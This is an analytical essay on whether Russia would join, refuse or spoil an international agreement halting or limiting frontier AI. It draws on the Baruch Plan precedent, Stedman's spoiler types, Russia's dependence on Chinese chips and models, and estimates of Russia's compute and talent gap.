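The best-documented Soviet motive is the determination to have a bomb. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. This is a late recollection, but the continuing bomb programme supports it.

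Holloway also finds that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. A coherent counter-proposal served this purpose even if nobody expected it to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the Soviet government hoped to embarrass the United States and learn about its atomic programme, but they caution that historians have written less about the Soviet side than the American one.

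The evidence for distrust comes mostly from public speeches, which were partly propaganda. In March 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the proposed control body. He refused to put the fate of the Soviet economy in its hands, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). The complaint was plausible, since the Soviet Union had just been left with only Poland on its side.

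There is less evidence that status mattered. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's complaint that giving up the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great powers might be the first to cheat. The veto was a privilege of status, but it also had obvious practical value to a country that expected to lose votes. The episode is therefore much better evidence that Moscow would refuse terms it considered dangerous than that it would refuse terms that only lowered its status.

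The Soviet refusal in 1946 is also weak evidence of how Moscow would have answered a better offer. By the middle of that year, American officials had lost hope of an agreement and were negotiating partly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

### How far the parallel holds

Like the Soviet Union in 1946, Russia is behind in the technology and has a veto in the Security Council. It could also face a demand to accept inspections before the leading countries gave anything up. In one respect, a holders' agreement would be worse for Russia than Baruch's plan was for the Soviet Union. Baruch promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, while a holders' agreement would never require the leading countries to give up frontier AI.

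The Baruch Plan was closer to a general halt than to a holders' agreement, which counts against the view that Russia would welcome a halt. If every stage had been completed, no country would have had atomic weapons. But the United States would have kept its monopoly in the meantime, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust it to complete the plan. An AI halt would be easier for Moscow to accept if the leaders in AI stopped on the day it took effect and opened their data centres to inspection at the same time as Russia. The MIRI draft comes closer to this than the Baruch Plan did.

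The Soviet Union later accepted the NPT, which favours nuclear-weapon states, but by then it was one of them. This suggests that Moscow can accept an unequal treaty when it has the better position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the NPT's relative success with the rejection of the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would require and how restraint would benefit them.

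The parallel fails in several ways. First, the Soviet Union was able to catch up. American science advisers estimated in 1944 that other countries could do so within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. It could therefore refuse an agreement and still get the bomb. Russia has much poorer prospects in frontier AI, so it might refuse an agreement and still remain behind.

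Catching up may also be harder to define in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state has a secure second-strike capability, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. Russia might therefore have to keep pace with the leaders indefinitely, whereas the Soviet Union could aim for enough bombs to deter an attack.

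Another difference is that the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Giving up its programme would have left it without a nuclear deterrent against the United States, then the only atomic power. Russia now has thousands of warheads, so it can give up frontier AI and still deter an attack, unless other countries' AI makes those warheads vulnerable. The arsenal also makes it safer for Russia to refuse an agreement, since other states would hesitate to use force against a nuclear power.

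Russia's veto would also matter less because, unlike Baruch's proposal, an AI agreement would not have to pass through the Security Council. And while the Soviet Union was refusing only its main rival, Russia would be refusing its most important partner as well.

### What kind of spoiler Russia would be

After refusing, Russia could stay out or become a spoiler, a party that works to make an agreement between others fail because it expects to lose from it. The political scientist Stephen John Stedman developed the idea in 1997 to explain why peace processes in civil wars fail. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, world view and interests, and use violence to undermine it. A spoiler of an AI agreement need not use violence, but Stedman's division of spoilers into three types is still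 useful.

| Type | Goals | Stedman's remedy | What Russia might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific, though perhaps non-negotiable | Meet the demand, if the other parties can accept it | Ask for a council seat, then cooperate once it has one |
| Greedy | Expand when costs and risks are low, contract when they are high | Set rules over the long term, with rewards for keeping them and penalties for breaking them | Take the seat and ask for more, but retreat when this becomes expensive |
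| Total | Complete power, with no willingness to compromise | Defeat the spoiler, or go ahead without it | Keep obstructing after the founders meet its demands, even at heavy cost to itself |

Stedman calls going ahead without a spoiler the "departing-train" strategy. The other parties set a date, proceed whether or not the spoiler has joined, and protect themselves against it. The United Nations held an election in Cambodia despite a boycott by the Khmer Rouge, which Stedman classifies as a total spoiler, and the peace process survived.

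In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO was a limited spoiler. The United Nations met its costly demands while holding it to agreed rules, and RENAMO disarmed and entered parliament. Misjudging a spoiler's type can be dangerous. In Angola, mediators relied on inducements to manage the rebel movement UNITA, which Stedman considers a greedy spoiler. UNITA went back to war after losing the 1992 election, and about 300,000 people died.

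These cases are weak evidence for what Russia would do. Stedman studied five spoilers, all in civil wars of the 1990s and none with nuclear weapons, and describes his findings as provisional. The founders could hardly defeat Russia by force, so if it proved to be a total spoiler, they would have to go ahead without it. Whether that could work depends on how much damage Russia could do from outside the agreement.

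In 1946 the Soviet Union behaved most like a limited spoiler whose demand the others would not meet. Stedman stresses that a party with limited goals may still be willing to make great sacrifices for them. Moscow wanted its own bomb, and no version of the American plan allowed it one. The NPT let the Soviet Union keep its bomb, which helps explain why it could support a treaty that kept the bomb from most other countries.

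Russia is unlikely to be a total spoiler of an AI agreement. It has signed arms control treaties with its main rival for decades, and it would benefit from a halt that protected its deterrent. It is harder to say whether it would be a limited spoiler or a greedy one. If it mainly wanted recognition, a suitable place in the agreement might satisfy it. But if it won concessions by threatening to obstruct the agreement, it could repeat the threat the following year, and it would learn from each concession that the threat worked.

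The founders could learn something from the reasons Russia gave for its demands. According to Stedman, spoilers may cite fear and ask for protection, cite fairness and ask for greater benefits, or cite justice and ask for recognition. If Russia said it was afraid of inspection, the founders could offer privacy-preserving checks and equal inspection rights. If it then dropped the objection, the fear was probably real, but if it immediately raised a new one, it might be greedy or stalling.

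The founders could learn more about which type of spoiler Russia is by making one modest concession and setting a date for going ahead without it. A limited spoiler would settle if the concession met its main demand. A greedy one would ask for more but might settle as the date approached and it stood to lose more from exclusion. A total spoiler would keep obstructing the agreement. The test could mislead, because a spoiler can also sign and cheat. Stedman found that spoilers inside an agreement tend to work by stealth and comply just enough to seem sincere. A spoiler's type can also change when its leader does.

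### Rank without frontier AI

If Russia's main concern is standing, the founders could offer it a high rank even though it lacks frontier AI. France and China became permanent members of the Security Council, with vetoes, in 1945, before their first nuclear tests in 1960 and 1964. The founders could likewise offer Russia a permanent seat on the AI agreement's council, the title of co-founder, or a depositary's role like the one the Soviet Union had under the NPT.

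The status research gives this idea some support. *Prestige Matters*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, argues that Russia and China are more likely to contribute to global governance when they think it will enhance their prestige. Larson and Shevchenko also warn that the two countries are outsiders who do not always accept the rules of the liberal states at the centre of the international system. They are sceptical that conventional measures such as admission to international institutions will be enough. A founding role might appeal to Moscow more than an invitation to join a body that others had designed.

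Russia's seat could come without a veto over technical limits. The Soviet Union accepted a similar arrangement in February 1947, when Gromyko insisted on a veto over sanctions but agreed that the inspection body could make some of its own decisions by majority vote.

Moscow would still have reason to doubt the value of a title. The G7, a group of rich democracies, made Russia a full member in 1998, when its economy was in crisis, and suspended it in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. A seat that other members could not withdraw would be worth more, but it would not protect Russian secrets or warheads. Russia would also value the seat less if Britain, France and India each received one.

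A formal rank would be most convincing under a general halt, because Russia would sit with states that had accepted the same limits. Under a holders' agreement, Russian critics could point out that Russia had a seat on the council but no right to build what the other members had.

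## The view that Russia would follow China

The argument that Russia would follow China starts from Russia's dependence on China, which is its main source of AI chips and its biggest energy customer. If the United States and China founded an AI agreement together, Russia would therefore be in a different position from the Soviet Union, which did not depend on the country it defied when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Proponents of this view add that Moscow and Beijing talk about AI governance in nearly the same terms, and that Russia could not risk wrecking an agreement China wanted. They conclude that Russia would sign if and only if China did, even if signing meant a lesser AI status.

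### What Russia gets from China

Trade data provide the clearest evidence of dependence. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, found that China and Hong Kong supplied about 22 per cent of Russia's imports of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) and other advanced parts in 2021. By 2024 their share was 92 per cent.

The share rose because other suppliers left. In 2022 the United States banned sales of high-tech products to Russia, and South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also imposed bans. The Journal found that Russia's total imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war. If the two findings cover the same goods, then of every 100 units Russia used to import, China and Hong Kong supplied 22. In 2024 Russia imported only 16, of which they supplied about 15. Chinese deliveries therefore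 fell by roughly a third while the Chinese share quadrupled, so China did not replace any of what Russia lost from other suppliers.

These official figures miss smuggled goods, and a chip that arrives from Hong Kong may be an American design that a middleman resold. Beijing could still cut off much of this supply by policing the middlemen.

The Russian government has chosen to work more closely with China. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI work, to cooperate with China on AI research and development. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Russian government said it hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips, according to the Asia Society. Some leading Russian models are already adapted from Chinese ones.

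Chinese companies have been more cautious. Taiwan stopped making Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors in 2022, and the Russian government looked into moving production to two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Chinese manufacturers were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with a sanctioned country. They gave up the Russian orders to keep their access to American technology and markets.

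Russia depends on China outside AI too. Fortune (2026) reported that trade between the two countries was worth about $228 billion in 2025 and that China is the top customer for Russian oil and gas. But the May summit produced no visible progress on Power of Siberia 2, a gas pipeline to China that Moscow has badly wanted for years, so Beijing can evidently keep Russia waiting.

This gives China leverage, but using it would carry risks for China. Russia supplies China with energy, keeps their long border peaceful and often takes its side in the United Nations. An economic crisis in Russia would endanger all three, so Beijing would threaten to cause one only if it strongly wanted Russia's signature.

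### A common language on AI governance

Russia and China have issued joint texts on AI for several years. In August 2024 they announced a working group to exchange experience on regulating AI, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May 2025 Putin and Xi called for the UN to play the central role in AI governance, with respect for national sovereignty, as reported in Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025).

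Russia and China went further in May 2026. They criticised states that use AI to preserve or strengthen their global dominance, promised to coordinate their positions on AI in international organisations, and agreed to cooperate more closely on military AI. Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) noted that Xi and Putin issued a long joint text, while Xi's meeting with Trump a few days earlier had produced none.

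In October 2026, prime ministers Mikhail Mishustin and Li Qiang agreed to follow the development of AI together and share their experience of regulating it, according to Парламентская газета's *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The full communiqué, published by Xinhua, includes a plan to align technical standards in several industries, including AI.

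The BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes both countries, has taken a similar line. Its leaders adopted a declaration on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in 2025. Sergei Ryabkov, who represents Russia in BRICS negotiations, said the members were aligning their national positions and had no common binding rules. The members want the UN to coordinate AI governance, with national laws as its basis, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*.

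This record makes it likely that Russia and China would vote together against an American proposal that Beijing disliked. It is much weaker evidence that Russia would follow China into a treaty with training limits and foreign inspectors. Promises to consult and coordinate require little of Russia, which has not had to give up any AI capability to keep them.

The language in Russia and China's joint statements might even help Moscow refuse to follow Beijing. If Washington and Beijing wrote a treaty between themselves outside the UN, Russia could object that Xi had signed a statement calling for the UN to play the central role. It could also object to American inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, and to a holders' agreement because it preserved the dominance of two states. Putin and Xi began their May 2026 declaration by describing both countries as permanent members of the Security Council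 and important centres of power, according to Consortium News' *The Russian-Chinese Communiqué* (2026). Beijing would find that description awkward if it then told Moscow to accept a lower rank.

The two countries also disagree more than their declarations suggest. In *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, Przychodniak (2025) examined the statements their leaders issued between 2022 and 2025. He found that relations intensified after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but that discrepancies in the statements pointed to disputes between the two governments.

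### Pax Silica and WAICO

In an August 2026 interview with RBC television, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, described the international politics of AI as a contest between two groups. One is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Australia to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The other is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. Russia is a founding member of WAICO and does not belong to Pax Silica.

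Vesti's *Лавров: проект США Pax Silica в сфере ИИ* (2026) summarised an interview in which Lavrov said Washington had created Pax Silica to control the flow of semiconductors and other components. In his view, the Americans want to gather as many countries as possible under their umbrella, write rules on commercial and military AI that suit themselves, and stop members from defecting to China.

WAICO has a broader membership and a softer purpose. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China and Russia, they included Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and others in Asia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not sign. Iran, Vietnam and three other states signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign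 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

According to an analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO is supposed to widen access to AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks. In practice it would match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train officials and engineers, align technical standards and support open-source development. It covers only civilian AI, so the military cooperation that Putin and Xi agreed in May falls outside it.

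Russia has accepted its voting rules, although they give Russia no veto. Every member has a seat on the Council, and Russia's formal rank is the same as that of Laos. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. A quorum is two thirds of all members, or 26 of the 38, so as few as 18 votes could carry a decision against Russia's wishes.

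Russia moved quickly to join WAICO. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Mishustin's government accepted it twelve days later, as Vesti reported. Russia has no veto in WAICO, so it does not insist on one in every international body that deals with AI. But it gave up very little by joining. China has no veto either, a member can leave with a year's notice, and the organisation cannot limit training runs or inspect data centres. In return, Russia may get chips, training or computing time.

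China probably gains more from Russia's membership than Russia does. Veronika Blablová, a contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and open new markets for Chinese AI. Five other former Soviet republics, including Belarus and Kazakhstan, were among the first members, according to the RCC, a cooperation body for post-Soviet communications authorities. Countries that Russia regards as its neighbourhood may therefore start to look to China for AI standards and technology.

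Lavrov presented Russia as an opponent of blocs. "In principle, we are in favour of all this being discussed universally," he said, rather than in separate national or ideological "apartments". He called Pax Silica a form of closed-door cooperation, but did not think his criticism of blocs applied to WAICO, because any country may join it. Magliveras confirms that the WAICO agreement sets no conditions for membership, though the Council must approve each application.

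China's foreign ministry had taken the same position nine days before Lavrov's remarks appeared. A journalist asked about a report that Washington planned to tell partner countries not to join rival AI initiatives. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China opposed bloc confrontation and that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua.

An agreement between the United States and China would fit poorly with Lavrov's principle, because it would start with only two members, far fewer than either of the groupings he described. Russia could also cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But Lavrov could still accept such an agreement. If he can call WAICO universal because it is open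 to all, he could say the same of a treaty that two countries wrote and others were free to join.

### Where Russian and Chinese interests part

Russia has the most reason to follow China when both countries want the same thing, as they do when they resist American rules. An agreement among the countries that have frontier AI would divide them, because every restriction that protected China's position would also help keep Russia out of that group.

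A holders' agreement would also keep Russia dependent on China or the United States for the most capable AI as long as the agreement lasted. Today Russia uses Chinese models because they are cheap and available, and it can still hope to build its own. A general halt would harm Russia less in this respect, because China would also stop improving its models.

The Russia Program warns that Russia is exchanging dependence on American technology for dependence on Chinese technology. It cites a 2024 survey by K2 Cyber Security in which 30 per cent of companies said that replacing Western software had in effect meant switching to Chinese software. It also notes that Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left the Russian market within months in 2022. China could put similar pressure on Russia if Russian companies built everything on Chinese systems. It could not switch off open-weight models that they had already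 downloaded, but it could withhold newer models and the chips to run them.

Putin voiced the same concern at an AI conference in November 2025, saying, "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems." He made no exception for China. In practice his government has accepted such dependence because it has few alternatives, but it might be less willing to write that dependence into a treaty.

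Beijing has been willing to discuss AI with Washington without Moscow, in a dialogue the two governments set up in 2026. On 23 October, two days after Mishustin and Li issued their communiqué, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States were able and obliged to develop and govern AI properly together. He wanted them to discuss rules and standards that would apply worldwide. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, he did not mention Russia. Wang was speaking to two American visitors and may have chosen his words to please them, but the idea that two countries could work out rules for everyone else is hard to reconcile with the equality he and Lavrov usually invoke.

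China also has little reason to want Russia as a third member of the council that runs an agreement. Under a consensus rule, China could already block anything it disliked. A Russian vote would add nothing to that power, and it would let Moscow block decisions that China wanted, including a compromise with Washington. Russian support is worth more at the UN, because votes in the General Assembly add up and a Russian veto can spare China from casting its own. Beijing might therefore ask Russia to praise the agreement at the UN while keeping Russia off the council.

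Whether Russia followed China would depend on what China asked of it. China might join an AI agreement and press Russia to do the same, join but protect Russia from the terms, or stay out.

### If China joins and presses Russia to join

Beijing could press Russia hard without issuing an ultimatum. If China applied the MIRI draft's restrictions on selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty and stopped the middlemen in Hong Kong, Russia would be left with about 1 per cent of its pre-war supply, plus whatever it could smuggle. China could tell Moscow that it was only doing what the treaty required, and that Russia could end the restrictions by signing.

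China could also offer rewards, such as computing time in Chinese data centres or a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses. In the earlier illustration, Russia needed compensation worth more than 10 to join a general halt that would go ahead without it, and more than 16 to join a holders' agreement. Suppose losing Chinese chips would leave Russia worse off by 6 and the computing time was worth 5. Joining would then be better for Russia than staying out by 11, which is enough for a general halt. For a holders' agreement, the founders would have to offer about 5 more, perhaps through a council seat or American assurances about nuclear forces.

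These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two agreements should hold for a wide range of values. Russia would probably join a general halt if China insisted. It would ask for changes first, such as a role for the UN or a title that made it look like a co-founder, and China could help it get them. Russia could then tell its public that it had joined a Chinese-backed agreement to restrain the United States, which would sound better than submitting to an American one.

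A holders' agreement would be a much harder test of this view. Russia might sign, but it would probably delay, bargain with both founders and seek exemptions. It might accept ranking below a partner more easily than ranking below an enemy, because China would be less likely to use its advantage against Russia. But ranking below China might also be more humiliating, since Moscow has spent years describing the partnership as one of equals. The evidence does not show which effect would be stronger.

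There is no good precedent for China demanding such a sacrifice. Russia's entry into WAICO shows that Moscow will join a Chinese project that requires little of it. Beijing has called for talks to end the war in Ukraine, but it has not made trade with Russia depend on them, so the war does not show how Moscow would respond to real Chinese pressure.

It is also unclear how hard China would push Russia to sign. If Russia is too far behind to build frontier AI, its signature would add little to the agreement's safety, and China would have little reason to risk a quarrel over it. China would care more if Russia became a place where others could evade the limits. Russia would probably respond faster to a threat to buy less of its oil than to anything involving chips, but carrying it out would disrupt China's own energy supply. Such a threat would be out of proportion to the benefit unless the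 United States refused to sign without Russia.

### If China joins and shields Russia

China might instead accept limits on itself and help Russia avoid them. It could insist on a treaty that placed no duties on outsiders, or join a stricter one and enforce it loosely. Under the MIRI draft, for example, it could use its veto on the Executive Council to block a surprise inspection of a Russian data centre. But China alone could not authorise a monitored Russian training run, because American inspectors would also have to approve the run.

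This would be the best outcome for Moscow, especially under a general halt. Its rivals would stop advancing, and Russia would remain free to act without accepting inspectors or a formally lower rank. In the earlier illustration, it would gain 15 in security and avoid most of the loss of 10. Russia would probably stay outside the agreement, or join as an observer if that were allowed, while praising China's part in it and criticising America's. It would have no reason to undermine the agreement.

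Past behaviour suggests that China would give Russia some protection, mostly when it could do so quietly and at little risk to itself. Western sanctions have not stopped GPUs from reaching Russia through China and Hong Kong, so Beijing either tolerates this trade or makes little effort to stop it. But Chinese chipmakers would not manufacture Russian processors when doing so could expose them to American sanctions. China has also abstained on several UN resolutions that Russia vetoed, rather than voting with Russia.

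An AI agreement could make that help harder for China to keep giving. If Russia were exempt, Chinese companies could in principle send chips there and train forbidden models on Russian territory. The United States has already restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and it would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left this route open. China would then have to choose between protecting Russia and keeping its agreement with the United States. Under a strict treaty it would probably give up most of the protection, and Russia would face much the same pressure as if China had demanded its signature from the start.

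China could easily protect Russia under a looser agreement, with incident notifications or general safety promises, because such an agreement would require little of Russia. The arrangements Washington and Beijing have made so far are of this kind, and Russia can accept them without either following China or defying it.

### If China stays out

A general halt would be very unlikely without China, because the United States would probably not stop its own work while its main rival continued. An American-led agreement would more likely reserve frontier AI for the United States and a few allies and restrict the other members. Russia would almost certainly refuse to join, because it would be giving up its freedom to develop AI in return for promises from governments that are sanctioning it, and it would risk losing its supply of Chinese chips.

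Lavrov's comments on Pax Silica show how Moscow would describe such an agreement. China has also expressed doubts about slowing AI down. When the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that spreading "threat narratives" would only hinder global governance, according to Xinhua. If Beijing rejected an agreement on those grounds, Russia could repeat the argument and would not be alone in refusing.

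If Russia and China both refused an agreement, that would reveal little about whether Russia follows China, because Russia would have refused anyway. The same is true if both joined a general halt that Russia already wanted. The view is tested only when China asks Russia to accept something that Russia would otherwise reject. The most likely example is an agreement among the countries that have frontier AI, including China. Nothing in the diplomacy of 2024 to 2026 comes close to such a test.

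The United States could try to separate Russia from China by offering Russia a place in an agreement that China had rejected. The offer would have to include sanctions relief and a reliable supply of chips to replace what Russia might lose from China. American companies could provide the chips, but Russia would have reason to doubt that the supply would last, because those companies left quickly in 2022 and the next US administration could reverse the policy. A narrower deal would be easier. For instance, Russia and the United States could agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Russia could sign that without China because it would not affect Russia's AI development or its Chinese suppliers.

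## How far behind Russia is, and whether limits on AI would bind it

The bargains considered so far assume that Russia has little chance of building frontier AI. In the illustrative inequality, staying free to try was worth only 4 to Russia, well below the 15 it gained in security from a general halt. If that is right, Russia would give up little by agreeing to a halt. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 confirms that Russia is very far behind in chips, money and people, but it is less far behind in models. Sberbank, now called Sber, has trained several that exceed the limits MIRI proposes.

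### Chips and electricity

Russia cannot make the chips that train large models. Its chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips in Russia by 2030, according to To Vima. TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, began selling such chips in 2011, and American manufacturers are now moving to 2 nanometres. Baikal, a Russian chip designer, expects to launch AI accelerators around 2029 or 2030, but they already compare badly with Nvidia's latest products, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

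Russia therefore depends on imports, which have shrunk. Recorded imports of AI chips had fallen by 84 per cent by 2024, and smuggling seems to have become harder since then. bne IntelliNews repeats an estimate by Novaya Gazeta that grey-market deliveries fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. An AI server usually holds eight accelerators, so a few dozen servers would contain only a few hundred. Counts of smuggled goods are inexact, but even a large error would leave Russia with a tiny supply. Nvidia can also now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in, and can block chips used in Russia.

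Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer is an example of this trade. The university paid at least 2.8 billion roubles (about $30 million) for parts sold under a brand name unknown on the world market, according to T-invariant's *Sunny Peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024), which used state procurement records. The seller was a Chinese firm that trades on AliExpress. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* put the number of accelerators at around 100. That is about $300,000 per accelerator, including networking and other equipment, when a top accelerator normally cost $30,000 to $40,000. Either the machine has more chips than the university announced or the middlemen charged a large markup.

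Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but Russia has to compete for them. Sber hopes to run its flagship model, GigaChat, on chips that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also want, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). Chinese suppliers put domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews describes Russian firms waiting for years.

Russia is also short of electricity in the places where its AI companies work. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. A single American campus, run by xAI outside Memphis, already operates at 1.3 gigawatts.

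### What one exaflop would buy

The Russian government wants the country's supercomputers to reach a combined one exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, by 2030. The significance of this target depends on which operations it counts. Scientific computing usually needs precise 64-bit numbers, but AI training works well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which the same chip processes many times faster.

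An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so one exaflop is the combined peak of about 1,000 H100s. Chips can't sustain their peak in real training. If these averaged 40 per cent of it, they would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the MIRI draft bans training.

| Precision assumed in the target | Peak speed of one H100 | H100s in one exaflop | Time for a 10^24 FLOP run |
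|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with a shortcut that skips zeros | 4 petaflops | 250 | 116 days |
| 16-bit | 1 petaflop | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 64-bit | 0.067 petaflops | 15,000 | 2 days |

(A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop. In every row the run itself uses 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed.)

The 64-bit reading seems the most likely. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* describes a government plan to increase the country's computing power tenfold. If this is the same target, Russia started from about 0.1 exaflop. At 16-bit precision, that would equal about 100 H100s for the whole country, which is hard to believe when one university has about 100 accelerators. MSU-270's advertised 400 "AI petaflops" comes to 4 petaflops per accelerator, so it seems to use the unit in the table that gives the largest number.

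Even 15,000 H100s would be a small fleet by Chinese standards. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026 and plans to have 9,800 by 2030, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. The Chinese figures also lack a stated precision. If they are 16-bit and Russia's target is 64-bit, China already has about 150 times as much capacity as Russia hopes to have in 2030, and by then it would have about 650 times as much. If both are 16-bit, China already has 2,185 times Russia's target and would have 9,800 times as much by 2030.

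Few Russian institutions have much computing power to build on. The Higher School of Economics upgraded its supercomputer in December 2025 to a peak of 3.5 petaflops, making it the tenth most powerful on the Russian ranking, though about 50 H100s could match it at 64-bit precision. The government approved a supercomputing roadmap in March 2026, but part of it is to draft a strategy for a research network and a concept for a federal programme, according to Interfax (2026).

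### Money and people

Russian companies have a combined AI hardware budget of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, according to bne IntelliNews, which does not explain how it got the figure. It puts the 2026 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $635 billion to $665 billion. By October, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's figures. The American companies are therefore spending roughly 250 to 500 times as much. Their totals include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, which makes the gap look a little larger than it is, but Russian buyers also pay more for each chip.

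The budget is also hard to reconcile with the collapse in smuggling. At $60,000 per accelerator, well above the normal price, $1.5 billion would buy 25,000 of them, but dozens of smuggled servers would contain only a few hundred. The companies may be buying Chinese chips or failing to spend the money, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. If both are roughly right, Russia's immediate problem is finding sellers.

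According to To Vima, Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The venture capital figure understates Russian investment in AI, because most of the country's AI work takes place inside Sber, Yandex and a few other large companies that do not need venture capital.

Estimates of how many skilled workers Russia has lost vary in quality. Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 information-technology specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Few of them would have been AI researchers. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian technology worker who now runs a startup in Prague, thinks 70 to 80 per cent of the country's most talented AI workers have gone. This is her impression, and she probably knows more people who left than people who stayed. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* quotes a source who knew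 several people from Yandex's language-model team who had moved abroad, some of them to OpenAI.

The state plans to train replacements. In February 2024 Putin signed a decree that raised the target for AI graduates from 3,000 a year in 2022 to 15,500 a year by 2030, TASS reported. If the number rises steadily, universities would produce about 80,000 graduates over those eight years. That would help companies that want to use AI, but a new graduate cannot replace someone who has already trained a large model. The decree also listed shortages of computing capacity and skilled staff among the country's problems.

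Russia still produces good research on a small scale. In 2024, its specialists published 111 papers at top-ranked AI conferences and 165 articles in leading journals, against a target of 90 articles, according to the science ministry (Minobrnauki) report *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. NeurIPS, one of those conferences, accepted about 4,000 papers that year.

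### Russian models and their Chinese parts

In July 2026 the Russian parliament passed a law that distinguishes two kinds of Russian AI. A "sovereign" model is developed entirely by a Russian company and runs on servers in Russia. A "national" model may contain open-source foreign components. The second category was necessary because most Russian models belong in it.

Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all of them except GigaChat were built on Qwen, the open-weight family from China's Alibaba. According to bne IntelliNews, which reported the tests, T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 comes from Qwen3-32B, and Cotype, from the phone company MTS, comes from Qwen-2.5-32B. Yandex confirms in its documentation that its Alice AI model started from the weights of Qwen3-235B, and says this made training about ten times faster than starting from random weights.

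GigaChat appears to have borrowed DeepSeek's design rather than its weights. Its developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek V3 inspired it, and The Moscow Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of an older version, GigaChat MAX. The newer models share several of DeepSeek's design features, and GigaChat 4 uses its method for handling long texts. Sber says it trained the weights itself, and SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a listing that reads like Sber's advertising, calls the model entirely original. Copying a published design saves a company years of research, but it still has to pay for the full training run, most of which it could avoid by copying the weights.

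Estimates of Russia's overall lag vary widely. Industry leaders put it at about six months in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on machine-learning systems, told The Bell that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind. An estimate attributed to the Higher School of Economics is three to five years. The first two are industry opinions, and executives who want investors and state support have reason to make the gap sound small. An estimate in years is also hard to interpret without knowing which models or industries it refers to.

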